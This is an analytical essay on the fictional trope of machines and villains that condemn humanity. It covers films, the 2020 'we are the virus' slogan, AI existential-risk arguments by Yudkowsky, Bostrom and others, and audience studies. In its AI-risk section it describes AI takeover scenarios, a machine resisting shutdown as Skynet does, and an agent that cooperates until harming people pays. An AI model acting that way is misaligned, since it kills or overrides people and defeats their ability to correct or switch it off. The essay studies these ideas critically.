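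These films give only limited support to the idea that a machine makes the verdict sound impartial because it has no family, country or fortune to protect. Smith wants to escape a place he hates, VIKI ends up in charge, and Ultron is taking revenge on his maker. Thanos and Zobrist use the fairest procedures, since they leave the choice of victims to chance. Gould also finds that films present the logic of human and alien villains as "cold and inhuman", so writers seem to associate that manner with the argument, whoever makes it.

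The films can't show whether audiences trust a machine's verdict more, because they differ in too many other ways. A proper test would attribute the same speech to a machine and to a person, and ask which version people found more convincing. Impartiality wouldn't justify the killing anyway. Thanos treats everyone equally by choosing his victims at random, but his decision to kill depends on a forecast about growth and a judgment about what lives are worth, and the random choice doesn't support either of them.

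### Whether the films discredit environmentalists

Svoboda accuses *Infinity War* of sending the "toxic message" that environmentalism equals mass murder. He traces this message to the plot, in which the villain describes a slow, real problem, then proposes something so terrible that stopping him becomes the urgent problem. Once the heroes have won, everyone forgets the original one. He notes that nobody in the second *Kingsman* film mentions population or the environment. In *Infinity War*, nobody tells Thanos about the places in Marvel's own films where people seem to live more sustainably, such as the African kingdom of Wakanda.

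Other critics make similar complaints. The Mary Sue's *The True Villainy of Fictional Eco-Terrorists* objects that filmmakers seldom distinguish between too many people and too much consumption, a failure that is also the main flaw in Thanos's reasoning. *We Don't Need Another Green Anti-Hero*, in the magazine of the environmental organization Sierra Club, awards Thanos "the eco-terrorist Oscar". An essay from the University of Colorado Boulder (2021) argues that such stories lead viewers to "associate environmentalist with villain."

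Conservatives drew different conclusions from the same films. NewsBusters, a site that accuses the media of liberal bias, treated the *Godzilla* and *Aquaman* trailers as more Hollywood preaching about people ruining the planet. Svoboda reports that some conservative writers welcomed *Infinity War* because its villain, Thanos, seemed to them a left-wing thinker. The films can hardly be effective propaganda for both sides, and each side may mainly notice what annoys or pleases it.

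Gould's study partly supports the critics. He rated how far each film justifies its environmental violence and how severe the worst planned or completed act is. Films tended to justify the violence less the worse it was, with a correlation of −0.74 between the two ratings. Blockbusters also make real radicals look far more dangerous than they are. Gould cites a count of more than 27,100 attacks over 38 years, of which 98% targeted property and 99.7% injured nobody.

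But only eight of the 32 films Gould rated belong to his category of blockbusters with an environmental villain. Twenty present the violence as largely or fully justified, including *Avatar* and its sequel, which are among the most successful films ever made. Gould did all the rating himself, so another viewer might score some films differently, and he didn't measure what audiences came to believe. The claim that these films turn people against environmentalists is therefore still a hypothesis.

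Defenders reply that a persuasive villain makes audiences think. Ezell observes that viewers hear two competing claims, that humanity is worth fighting for and that it has gone too far. A Gizmodo reviewer wrote that any environmentalist would be "uncomfortably familiar" with Thanos's logic, which suggests the film could prompt environmentalists to examine their own side's ideas. *Avengers in the Anthropocene*, from the Penn Program in Environmental Humanities, discusses *Infinity War* alongside serious novels as a story about extinction.

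According to Hyperallergic's *A New Trend Among Superhero Movies*, viewers sided with the villains of three of the five highest-grossing films of 2018, including Thanos. "Thanos is right" became a popular joke. Hundreds of thousands of people joined a Reddit forum so that its moderators could imitate Thanos by banning half the members at random, and more than 300,000 were banned.

The defense is strongest for the novel of *Inferno*, which leaves readers with a plan that kills nobody and a decision still to make. It is weaker for *Kingsman* and *Infinity War*, because viewers can examine an argument that no character answers, but they have to supply the missing facts themselves. Many people who joked that Thanos was right had presumably never worked out how long his remedy would last.

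The sequel to *Infinity War*, *Avengers: Endgame* (2019), comes closest to an answer in a brief exchange five years after the snap. Captain America mentions that he has seen whales in the Hudson River, which now has fewer ships and cleaner water. His friend Natasha threatens to hit him with a peanut butter sandwich if he is about to tell her to look on the bright side. She doesn't deny that the whales are back, but they don't console her for the loss of half of everyone she knew.

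### "We are the virus"

Less than a year later, many people said much the same about a real disaster. In mid-March 2020, as countries locked down against COVID-19, a Twitter user praised reports of cleaner air and water and concluded, "Coronavirus is Earth's vaccine. We're the virus." The tweet had nearly 300,000 likes by mid-April, according to Econ4's *The eco-fascist virus* (2020).

Stories about animals spread along with the slogan. Wellesley College's *Harmless tweets or hidden ecofascist threat?* lists swans in the canals of Venice, wild boars in the streets of Barcelona, and elephants asleep in gardens in Yunnan, China, after drinking corn wine. Many of the stories and images turned out to be fake.

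Some of the environmental improvement was real. Popular Science's *Those ‘nature is healing’ memes stem from a problematic take on environmentalism* reports that emissions fell in China and several European countries as air travel nearly stopped. By late March, electricity use was down about 10% in Spain and France and about 20% in Italy. This happened because people stayed at home, not because fewer of them were alive. If anything, it is evidence against Smith and Valentine, since it shows that changes in behavior can reduce pollution within weeks. It also shows how much hardship abrupt changes cause, and few people would choose to live that way permanently.

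Kossmann, in her essay for the American Historical Association, describes the parodies of the slogan as "gleefully ironic", with a tone quite unlike their words. Even at the time, people disagreed about what the parodies were mocking. In a May 2020 MetaFilter discussion, *Nature is Healing*, one commenter who had first seen the joke in a post about London's pigeons wanted to keep things "goofy rather than acidic". Another hoped the parodies were aimed more at the sentimental animal stories than at the disturbing tweet about a virus.

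Critics also accused the slogan's users of ecofascism. The New Statesman (2020) describes ecofascism as disguised ethnic nationalism that values the planet above human lives, especially those of ethnic minorities. Tom Regan objected to sacrificing any individual to the whole, but the critics of 2020 were more concerned with which individuals would suffer. Grist argued that celebrating the pandemic's environmental effects indirectly endorsed mass suffering among the most vulnerable people, who had contributed least to climate change.

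The charge fits the slogan's implications better than most of its users' intentions. Heraldo Filipino reported that the tweet's author later explained he had wanted to share something positive and didn't want everyone to die. The New Statesman was reluctant to call everyone who repeated the phrase an ecofascist, and Grist accepted that many of them didn't see its implications. In Kidd's terms, these people had delivered a misanthropic verdict without becoming enemies of mankind.

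Some people used the slogan in bad faith. Stickers celebrating the virus carried Extinction Rebellion's name, and the New Statesman reported that far-right activists had made them to discredit the group. Svoboda had accused *Infinity War* of attributing a murderer's opinion to environmentalists, and the activists did the same thing deliberately. The trick worked for a while because so many people had already said something similar sincerely.

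Unlike Smith, people who posted "we are the virus" included themselves. But a healthy young person could post it from home in reasonable safety, while the disease was most dangerous to people who were old, sick or poor.

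## The objection that real AI danger comes from indifference, not hatred, 2007 to 2026

Many researchers who worry about AI think a dangerous machine might have no opinion about humanity, unlike nearly all the human and machine villains discussed so far. It could kill people to use the land they live on or to stop them from switching it off, much as a road crew destroys an anthill without disliking ants. If these researchers are right, the trope is wrong about the motive, and people who learn about AI from it will watch for the wrong warning signs.

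### Films as evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, which campaigned against Asimov's Three Laws in 2004. More than half the time he tried to explain advanced AI, people first asked him about *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) argues that people who reason from such stories treat fictional events as evidence about the world.

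When Yudkowsky asked people to suppose that someone built a very smart AI, they would ask whether that hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as though the war had really happened on another planet. He doesn't accuse them of believing the films, since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on August 29, 1997, the date of Skynet's attack in the story. He once did the same thing himself. Someone cited a character from a Vernor Vinge novel to suggest that linking brains to computers wouldn't make people much smarter, and Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware.

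Invented events are poor evidence partly because writers choose them to entertain. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who remarked that humanity suddenly dying out without warning may be far more probable than a victory over robot warriors, but wouldn't be much fun to watch in a film. Stories also have to commit to details. Yudkowsky parodies a story that gives probabilities instead, with a hero who carries a titanium sword with 30% probability and a crowbar with 20%.

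Each added detail makes a prediction less likely. Yudkowsky calls the idea that AIs will keep people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, a 100-bit proposition, which means one possibility among 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Each bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities, so 98 bits would narrow them to four. Almost all the work lies in getting that far, and someone who starts by asking whether *The Matrix* will come true has skipped it. (The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has counted the possibilities.)

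This objection applies to the plots of these stories but not to the arguments their characters make. Agent Smith's claims about mammals are wrong because of how reindeer and voles behave, and they would be just as wrong if a biologist had made them. Researchers also invent stories. Their usual example of a dangerous AI, a machine that turns the planet into paperclips, is as fictional as Skynet. Its advantage is that it is meant to show what follows from certain assumptions, which readers can then examine. But it is also vivid, and people may remember it as they remember a film. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* tries to avoid this problem by pairing thirteen ways that superintelligent AI could go wrong with real cases in which a similar pattern did serious harm.

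### Goals that leave people out

The best-known statement of the objection is in Yudkowsky's (2008) chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He writes, "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you," but people are made of atoms "which it can use for something else." He imagines an AI that has learned to build things atom by atom and rearranges the solar system to suit its goal. It wouldn't need robot armies or blackmail, and people would lose before they could finish thinking that they should act.

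*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives two arguments that explain how an AI could reach this point, which Bostrom developed further in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (one an agent pursues for its own sake). Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, which is useful whatever the ends are. A brilliant machine's only final goal could therefore be to count the grains of sand on a beach. People often cite the thesis against the hope that a very intelligent machine would recognize human worth. It also counts against the trope, because intelligence alone wouldn't lead a machine to care about human guilt.

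Bostrom's second argument, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same instrumental ones. Besides survival and resources, he lists keeping the final goal unchanged, becoming more intelligent and improving technology. Even a modest goal can lead to unlimited demand for resources. In Bostrom's example, an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use more resources to check its count, and it would keep checking as long as it had nothing better to do. Bostrom notes that people might be threats to such an agent, and that "they certainly constitute physical resources."

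He also warns against attributing human motives to machines without a reason. He borrows Yudkowsky's example of old science fiction magazine covers that showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists apparently never asked why a giant insect would find a woman attractive. Similarly, nobody has explained why Agent Smith, a program, would be disgusted by the smell of people.

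The objection's most popular image comes from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who said in a 2015 Reddit Q&A that someone in charge of a hydroelectric project doesn't hate ants but will still flood an anthill that lies in the way. Tegmark repeats the comparison in *Life 3.0* (2017), and the site Quotewise records his version of the conclusion, that the real risk "isn't malice but competence."

Yet Tegmark, also a physicist, quotes Agent Smith's speech in the same book. In his "Conquerors" scenario, an AI gets rid of humanity, possibly because it sees people as a threat or a waste of resources, or because it disapproves of how recklessly they manage the planet. The first two reasons require no opinion about humanity, but the third is essentially Smith's. By Yudkowsky's standard, quoting the speech does no harm if it only illustrates a possible motive, but the speech isn't evidence that a machine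 would think this way.

In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, Eden (2016) goes further and concludes that the risks of AI arise from indifference, "*not* malevolence". Eden replaces Hawking's dam with a motorway and adds two more examples. People keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, and they hunted the sea mink to extinction without setting out to exterminate it. These examples differ from the anthill because the ants were in the way, whereas people wanted something from the pigs and the minks. An indifferent machine could harm people for either reason.

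Yudkowsky returned to the argument with Nate Soares in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AIs don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect." The book's online notes, *Resources for Chapter 5*, add that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even a little.

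An indifferent AI would kill people only if it also had great power and a goal that it could serve better by taking what people need or by getting rid of them. In another of Tegmark's scenarios, the "Gatekeeper" is a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to stop anyone from building another one, with as little interference as possible. It doesn't care what else people do and wouldn't save them from dying out, but it has no reason to cause their extinction.

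### A machine that scores its plans

A small calculation shows how much difference hatred makes. Suppose a machine gives each of its plans the score

G + wH

where G is how well the plan achieves the machine's goal, H is the share of people who survive, and w is the weight the machine gives to their survival. An indifferent machine has a w of zero. A machine that hates people has a negative w, and one that cares about them has a positive w. The table uses invented numbers for three plans.

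| Plan | G | H | Score if w = 0 | Score if w = −100 | Score if w = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: spare people | 90 | 1 | 90 | −10 | **110** |
| B: take their land | **100** | 0.1 | **100** | 90 | 102 |
| C: take their land and hunt the survivors | 95 | 0 | 95 | **95** | 95 |

The indifferent machine chooses B, and nine-tenths of humanity dies. It leaves the survivors alone because hunting them would mean giving up five points of its goal. The hateful machine gives up those five points to hunt them and chooses C. The caring machine gives up ten points and chooses A. Hatred therefore accounts for only the last tenth of the deaths under plan C, since the indifferent machine would have caused the rest.

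Plan B scores highest for any w between −50 and about 11. A machine would take the land whether it mildly disliked people, was indifferent to them or was mildly fond of them, so a little goodwill isn't enough when the gain is large. Yudkowsky calls this gain an opportunity cost in a list of claims that the economist Bryan Caplan answered one by one. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", though he found much of the first claim too full of jargon to judge.

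People disagree about how much a real AI would gain by killing people. One commenter on the essay *But why would the AI kill us?* estimates that the extra resources would be between a billionth and a trillionth of what an AI could have anyway. If plan B were better than plan A by only a billionth of 100 points, any w above about 0.0000001 would save people. On these numbers, caring about people a tiny amount could be enough for an AI to spare them, so Yudkowsky and Soares's case depends heavily on their claim that it probably wouldn't care even a little. The commenter still thinks an AI takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions, partly because a machine that developed as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat.

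The survivors might also be a threat. According to the essay, killing people sounds easier than watching them well enough to stop them from building a rival AI: "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" Suppose the survivors under plan B have a 20% chance of building a rival that would lower the machine's score by 50 points. The expected score of B falls to 90, and even an indifferent machine now prefers C. It hunts people down just as the hateful machine does, so we can no longer infer its motive from its behavior.

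### If the goal is the biosphere

So far, G hasn't depended on what people are like. But suppose someone builds a machine to protect the biosphere, and its goal score is

G = 100 − 40H

so that people cost the biosphere 40 points when all of them are alive. Suppose also that attacking them does ten points of damage, through fires and abandoned reactors, for instance. The machine still has a w of zero. Sparing everyone scores 60, leaving a tenth alive scores 86, and leaving nobody scores 90. The machine chooses to kill everyone, without hating anyone.

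If asked to explain itself, this machine could truthfully give the first three steps of Smith's argument: humanity does a certain harm, the biosphere counts for more than people's lives, and no milder plan scores as well. It wouldn't need the fourth step, that it is entitled to act, because it only compares scores. A machine can therefore accuse humanity and still be indifferent to people. The distinction between hatred and indifference is clear in the anthill example, but it does little to separate this machine from the trope's villains.

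Klaatu's advice to mend our ways would also work on such a machine, at least for a while. If people changed their habits so that they did only five points of damage to the biosphere, sparing everyone would score 95 and killing everyone would still score 90. But the machine would attack as soon as it found a way to kill everyone that did less than five points of damage, and a more capable machine would be more likely to find one. Giving weight to human survival is safer, and is roughly the position of ecocentrists such as Callicott. With people's original habits, any w above 30 would lead the machine to spare them.

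The formula describes an ideal planner, and real systems may not resemble one. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that training a system with rewards doesn't prove that it tries to maximize them in use. They agree that whether AI will hate humanity is "the wrong question", and instead ask what objective a system pursues, what actions it can take, and whether people can check on it and intervene. But they are more cautious than Yudkowsky or Eden. Staying switched on helps with only some goals, and even then a particular system might not detect this or be able to act on it. Anyone who predicts extinction must also explain why every safeguard fails and why no group of people survives.

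### Machines in fiction that don't hate anyone

Critics who say that fictional machines hate people are right about AM, Smith and, by the end of *Age of Ultron*, Ultron, but wrong about several others. VIKI gives human survival an enormous weight and leaves freedom out of her calculation. The humanoids of "With Folded Hands" do much the same. Eden counts this kind of failure as indifference, warning that a well-meaning AI that didn't understand human values might decide to keep everyone on hallucinogenic drugs. That is a loose use of the word, since such an AI cares a great deal about people, but the warning shows that researchers take VIKI's mistake seriously.

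If Ultron's goal is world peace, he starts out much like the biosphere machine, and his charge against humanity follows from the goal Stark and Banner gave him. He also hates Stark, which makes him harder to reason with, but the first plan would have been deadly even without that hatred.

Some writers on AI safety think experts have been too quick to disown *The Terminator*. A 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum was titled "AI Risk Is Like Terminator; Stop Saying It's Not". They have a good case. Eden offers Skynet as the leading example of a malevolent machine, but Skynet attacks because its operators are trying to switch it off, and self-preservation is the first instrumental goal on Bostrom's list. People also gave Skynet control of nuclear weapons, the kind of access Sienicki and Sienicki want institutions to limit. The film is less realistic about what follows the attack, since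 its superintelligent machine fights a long war with visible robots and loses.

### Verdicts, grievances and imitation

Bostrom's arguments show that a machine could kill people without judging humanity, but they don't rule out a machine that does judge it. A machine might, for example, reason its way to a moral verdict. Bostrom allows that there may be moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, but he replies that a machine could be superb at planning and still be unable to understand them. According to a summary of David Chalmers' "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis", if Immanuel Kant was right that reason itself can guide values, people will have less control over what a superintelligent machine values, but the more rational the machine is, the better its values will be.

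A machine with better values might still think badly of humanity, but it wouldn't necessarily want to kill anyone. A misanthrope can respond to human failings by trying to help, as Halwani's teacher does. To reach Smith's conclusion, a machine would have to understand ethics well enough to see what people have done wrong, yet still think that killing children is the answer. Such a machine is possible, but its moral reasoning would be bad, and its intelligence would be no reason to defer to it.

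A moral argument against people also doesn't have to accuse them of wrongdoing. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2024) discusses conscious AIs that might get more well-being from each unit of resources than people do. If total well-being is what matters, such AIs could justifiably claim so many resources that people wouldn't have enough left to live on. No film in the trope makes this argument, which is harder to answer than Smith's because better human behavior wouldn't affect it. One answer is that well-being isn't the only thing that matters, and that people don't lose their right to live because someone else would benefit more from the resources they need.

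Some people already accept that machines might replace humanity. According to a New York Times report cited on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Google co-founder Larry Page told Elon Musk that different kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and "the best would win." Page's claim resembles Smith's remark that the future belongs to the machines, and it has the same weakness.

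Grievance is another possible motive. Fernandez and colleagues think that if people ever create conscious AIs and mistreat them, the AIs might retaliate, as they do in *R.U.R.* and "The Second Renaissance". Tegmark raises a related worry that a superintelligent AI kept under human control might, if conscious, experience its existence as slavery. Fernandez and colleagues believe that current AIs are probably not conscious, and they recommend that nobody try to build ones that are.

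A conscious machine that was badly treated wouldn't automatically become vengeful. Bostrom observes that an intelligent social species might well evolve to resent free riders, who benefit from others' work without contributing, but that an artificial mind needn't care about them at all. Čapek gave his robots this resentment, and they call man a parasite. A machine might still resist its owners because they interfere with its goal, but Sienicki and Sienicki stress that such resistance isn't evidence of hatred.

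Bostrom's point about resentment was stronger in 2012 than it is now. He thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, than one with humanlike values and dispositions. Today's leading systems learn from human writing, which is full of resentment, revenge and contempt, and includes stories about machines that feel all three. Bostrom allowed that an AI copied from a human brain might inherit that person's motives. A language model isn't a copy of anyone's brain, but it can imitate a hostile character without having any reason of its own for hostility. Researchers have begun to test this possibility with models trained on stories about AI. If a model playing such a character controlled something important, people would suffer the same harm whether or not its hatred was real.

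### Doubts about both pictures

Other critics find an indifferent machine as far-fetched as a hateful one. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". She said of a superintelligent system, "I don't believe that it wouldn't care about our values." This contradicts the indifference argument, but she gives no reason for it in the quoted remarks. If she means that such a system would understand that killing everyone is wrong, Bostrom would probably agree, but reply that a system can understand a value without acting on it.

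Mitchell also thinks that talk of extinction distracts from more important problems. Swoboda and colleagues examine one version of this complaint, that such talk increases hype and investment in AI. They find no evidence for it, and suggest that the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. Even if the complaint were correct, it would be a reason to talk less about the danger, but it wouldn't show that the danger is unreal.

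*Fear humans not artificial intelligence* argues that for the foreseeable future machines will threaten people only when other people direct them, "by malice or through carelessness". Giving a powerful machine a badly written goal is a form of carelessness, so this claim allows for much of the danger that the indifference argument describes. But the indifference argument has a real gap where malice is concerned, because a machine with no feelings about anyone can serve a person full of hatred. In that case the negative w comes from the user. GORT, who carries out a verdict that others have reached, is a better model for this danger than Smith or Skynet.

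In *Prometheus Wired*, a review of *Life 3.0*, Impett complains that Tegmark ignores both the practical difficulty of building a superintelligent machine and AI's role in global capitalism. The rapid progress of AI since 2017 has weakened the first complaint more than the second. Sienicki and Sienicki also give companies and governments a large role. Competitors may release a system too early because each fears that the others will, and an organization may divide responsibility among so many people that nobody stops a dangerous project. In such cases the system needn't have a goal that conflicts with human survival. Turchin and Denkenberger, who classify possible AI catastrophes by how capable the AI is, likewise find many that involve no paperclip maximizer. Indifference is therefore only one source of danger, though Eden presents it as the alternative to malevolence.

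### Which features of the trope mislead

The villain's speech is probably the most misleading feature of these stories, because it suggests that a dangerous machine will sound hostile and that a friendly-sounding one is safe. Bostrom describes an agent that cooperates with people as long as cooperation helps it calculate more digits of pi. If it ever expected to calculate more by destroying humanity, its behavior "would instantly take a sinister turn", though its goal would not have changed. Its earlier statements might have given people no warning.

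The stories also mislead when they make survival depend on what humanity deserves. That could be partly true of a machine with an environmental goal, since it would respond to how much damage people do, but a machine that needed their land for something else would treat a village of conservationists the same as an oil company. The long war that humans can win is a third invention, and it may make people too confident that they would have time to respond.

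Much of the rest of these stories is sound. A machine could resist being switched off, as Skynet does, or cause a disaster by following its instructions, as the humanoids do. People could put it in charge of weapons or an economy before they understood it, as they do in *Colossus*. Even the ecological motive isn't absurd, because someone could give a powerful AI the goal of restoring nature and forget to specify that people should survive.

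## What studies of audiences have found, 2013 to 2026

Critics who say the trope misleads people about AI assume that people take some of their beliefs from films. Since at least 2013, researchers have studied whether science fiction makes people afraid of AI and robots. Their studies show that many of the pictures people have of AI going wrong come from films. The evidence that watching the films changes what people expect from AI, or whether they support it, is much weaker. Most of the studies measure how much people fear AI, which reveals little about why they think a machine would attack.

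### What comes to mind first

Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues surveyed 1,936 American adults for *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The survey took place in March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released. They asked what first came to mind when people thought about artificial intelligence. Nearly half gave a general answer such as "robots" or "computers". About 13% described a danger, and 11% named a work of science fiction. Thirty-five people mentioned *The Terminator* or Skynet, 15 mentioned *I, Robot* or its star, Will Smith, and 10 mentioned HAL or *2001*.

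Even the *Terminator* films came to mind first for fewer than 2% of Americans. The danger people mentioned most often was AI taking over or ending the world, with 56 mentions, ahead of surveillance and job losses. Many answers were only a word or two long, so they show that some people feared a takeover but not what they thought would cause it.

In the summer of 2024, Elsey and Moss of the research group Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years (*British public perception of existential risks*, 2024). After weighting the answers to match the population, they estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI without prompting, about as many as would name natural disasters and far fewer than would name nuclear and similar weapons (42%) or pandemics (37%). When the polling company YouGov offered people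 a list of threats in 2023, about 17% chose AI or robots. Perhaps some people find the danger plausible only once someone suggests it, or feel silly raising it themselves.

The most common answer was climate change, at 58%. Most British adults seem to find it natural to name environmental damage as a way for humanity to end, with no machine involved. This is close to Klaatu's warning that people die if the Earth dies. If many people also expected a machine to punish humanity for that damage, they might name AI and climate change together. Elsey and Moss looked for causes that people named together and found no pairing strong enough to emphasize. But each person could list only three causes, which makes pairings hard to detect, and nobody asked respondents why AI would kill anyone.

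### Comparing viewers with everyone else

For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader, Toprac and colleagues asked 1,222 Americans in the spring of 2020 where they got their ideas about AI and compared their beliefs. In the sample, 228 people (19%) thought AI could take over the world, while 51% thought it could replace human jobs. People who said they learned about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think a takeover was possible.

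Nader and colleagues then compared people who thought entertainment portrayed AI realistically with people who thought it didn't. The percentages in the table come from their counts.

| Belief | Among those who find the portrayals realistic | Among those who don't |
|---|---|---|
| AI could take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| AI could replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| AI could run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |
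| I could feel affection for an AI | 42% | 15% |
| I am optimistic about the future of AI | 83% | 64% |

(The last two rows leave out people who didn't lean either way.)

Nader and colleagues describe people who find films about AI realistic as more likely to see AI as an apocalyptic robot, but the difference is small (108 of 455 people, against 33 of 175 in the other group). They report a p-value of 0.005, meaning that a gap this large would be very unlikely if the two groups held the same view. The usual chi-square test on those counts gives about 0.19, so the gap could easily be chance. People who find the films realistic are also more optimistic, by a much larger margin, which runs against the idea that believing the films makes people gloomy. They may be thinking of the helpful robots.

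In the same survey, about 51% of respondents called the portrayal of AI in *I, Robot* realistic, compared with 35% for the *Terminator* films and 29% for *The Matrix*. They may have been thinking of robots that carry shopping, or of the danger of letting one computer control them all, so the figure doesn't show how many found VIKI's argument convincing. More people called the film's portrayal of AI positive (23%) than negative (20%), and 45% called it a mixture, which is reasonable for a film that includes both VIKI and Sonny.

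Before the survey, Nader and colleagues held discussion groups with students and staff at the University of Texas at Austin and showed them clips from films including *Terminator 2* and *Avengers: Age of Ultron*. Only one participant considered doomsday realistic, but didn't expect it to look like the films. This participant imagined an AI that was "very smart in one way but extremely stupid in another way" and burned up the world while trying to optimize some product. That scenario closely resembles what AI researchers describe as a misspecified goal.

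### Why a correlation isn't enough

Even a large difference between viewers and nonviewers wouldn't show that films caused it. Suppose half of a group of 1,000 people are worriers by temperament. Among the worriers, 60% watch a lot of films about dangerous machines and 40% expect an AI takeover. Among the others, 20% watch a lot of these films and 10% expect a takeover. Suppose the films have no effect, so that within each half, viewers and nonviewers are equally likely to expect a takeover.

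In an invented example where the films have no effect, 130 of 400 viewers (about 33%) expect an AI takeover, compared with 120 of 600 nonviewers (20%). Viewers are still about 1.6 times as likely to expect one. Fear of AI could also lead people to seek out stories about it. Researchers can adjust for traits they have measured, such as age and education, but not for those they haven't.

A lack of correlation doesn't prove that films are harmless. Some may frighten people while others reassure them, and the two effects could cancel out. Films also reach people who haven't seen them, through jokes, headlines and conversation. If nonviewers pick up the same ideas this way, comparing them with viewers will make the films' influence look smaller than it is.

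Brewer and colleagues reduced one of these problems by interviewing 1,205 of their respondents again about six months later. They scored each person's support for AI from 0 to 4, using questions about developing it, funding it and banning it. Overall, the amount of science fiction people watched in March did not predict how their support had changed by late September.

They did find a relationship that depended on two other habits. According to their model, each step up in science fiction viewing changed a person's later support by about

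0.02 + 0.06N − 0.09T

where N is how often the person followed technology news and T is how often they talked about technology. All three habits ran from 0, for less than a few times a month, to 3, for nearly every day.

Among people who followed the news daily but hardly ever talked about technology, each step up in viewing frequency was associated with 0.20 points more support, so daily viewers were 0.6 points more supportive than people who rarely watched. Among people who talked about technology daily but ignored the news, each step was associated with 0.25 points less support, or about 0.75 points less across the whole range. At average levels of both habits, the difference was about 0.01 points per step, which explains why no overall effect appeared.

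Brewer and colleagues suggest that fans learned from technology news, which was more favorable than not at the time, to dismiss the villains as exaggerated, while people in conversation kept returning to the villains because they are more fun to discuss. This is plausible, but nobody recorded the conversations. The interactions also added little, raising the share of variation in support that the model explained from 48.5% to 49.3%. Asking about viewing first shows which came earlier, but an unmeasured factor could still have influenced both the viewing and the change in support.

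### Experiments

An experiment can deal with these problems because researchers choose at random who gets the story or the image. Any other differences between the groups, including differences in temperament, are then due to chance.

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter ran a survey experiment with a representative sample of 1,000 Americans on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. They published it in 2018 and summarize it in an article for Good Authority. Campaigners for a ban call the weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of borrowing fears from films. Young and Carpenter tested whether the label made people more hostile to the weapons. They also asked everyone which films and series they had seen from a list of popular ones. Half answered this before the questions about weapons, which brought the films to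 mind, and half answered it afterward.

Neither the label nor the reminder changed opinion in the sample as a whole. But people who had seen many science fiction films were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and among the keenest fans the opposition was stronger when the list of films came first. The first finding is only a correlation. The second is better evidence of influence, since people were randomly assigned to see the list first. It suggests that films can affect someone's judgment about real technology when they know the films well and have just thought about them. However, it comes from a small part of the sample, and findings from small groups often fail to replicate.

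Young and Carpenter conclude that most Americans who opposed autonomous weapons had real objections and weren't just repeating films. They base this partly on how few people mentioned science fiction when explaining their views. The experiment is also only loosely related to the trope, because people aim autonomous weapons at other people, and someone can want to ban them without imagining that a machine would condemn humanity.

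Brewer and colleagues describe another experiment, from 2021, that used one of the trope's villains. Bingaman and others showed people pictures of AI with a short argument about it. Some people saw menacing machines such as Skynet and Ultron, and others saw friendly helper robots. The argument presented AI either as a source of progress or as a danger that could get out of control. Support for AI was lowest among people who got the menacing pictures with the warning, and highest among those who got the friendly robots with the promise of progress.

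A picture of Ultron thus seems to strengthen a warning. But the picture contains none of his reasoning, and a viewer who had never seen the film would learn from it only that he looks dangerous. The experiment therefore shows that pictures and arguments can reinforce each other, but it does not test whether a villain's argument persuades anyone.

Stories can affect moral judgments as well as beliefs about facts. In three experiments, Jones and Paris (2018, *It's the End of the World and They Know It*) consistently found that dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. They found no evidence for the common belief that such stories make people lose trust in politics or feel powerless.

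This matters for the trope because the second step of the machines' argument is a claim about value. Viewers can know that VIKI is fictional and still leave the cinema a little more willing to accept that some people must be sacrificed for the rest. But Jones and Paris weren't studying stories about AI in particular, and dystopian stories usually justify violence by the rebels. Viewers who cheer for Morpheus might learn that it is right to fight an oppressive system, which is the opposite of what Smith argues. These experiments leave open whether viewers of the trope pick up the villain's moral reasoning or the hero's.

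### Interviews in Budapest

For *Envisioning AI futures* (2026), Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 university students in Budapest for up to an hour each, 30 in 2021–22 and another 30 in 2024–25, after ChatGPT had come into wide use. The students were 19 to 23 years old, and none was studying science or engineering. Vicsek and Pinter asked them to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and separately asked what they expected to happen.

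Students imagined bad futures with wars against robots, machine dictatorships or a world that no longer needed people. About a third used a film title in place of a description, and one answered, "Like the Matrix!" The good futures were mostly vague or modest. One student predicted better healthcare, better education and more security in every country, and others described robots that would cook and clean. More than half said the bad future was easier to imagine, and one explained that it has more potential for drama.

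Fifty of the 60 participants mentioned science fiction without prompting, although only 15 said they liked it. Eight said that it hadn't influenced them, but seven of those eight had brought it up themselves. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." People may use ideas from films without noticing, so Young and Carpenter's evidence that few Americans gave science fiction as a reason for opposing autonomous weapons may understate its influence. But people who mention a film didn't necessarily get their beliefs from it. Someone who already fears losing control of machines may mention *The Terminator* because others will know what it means.

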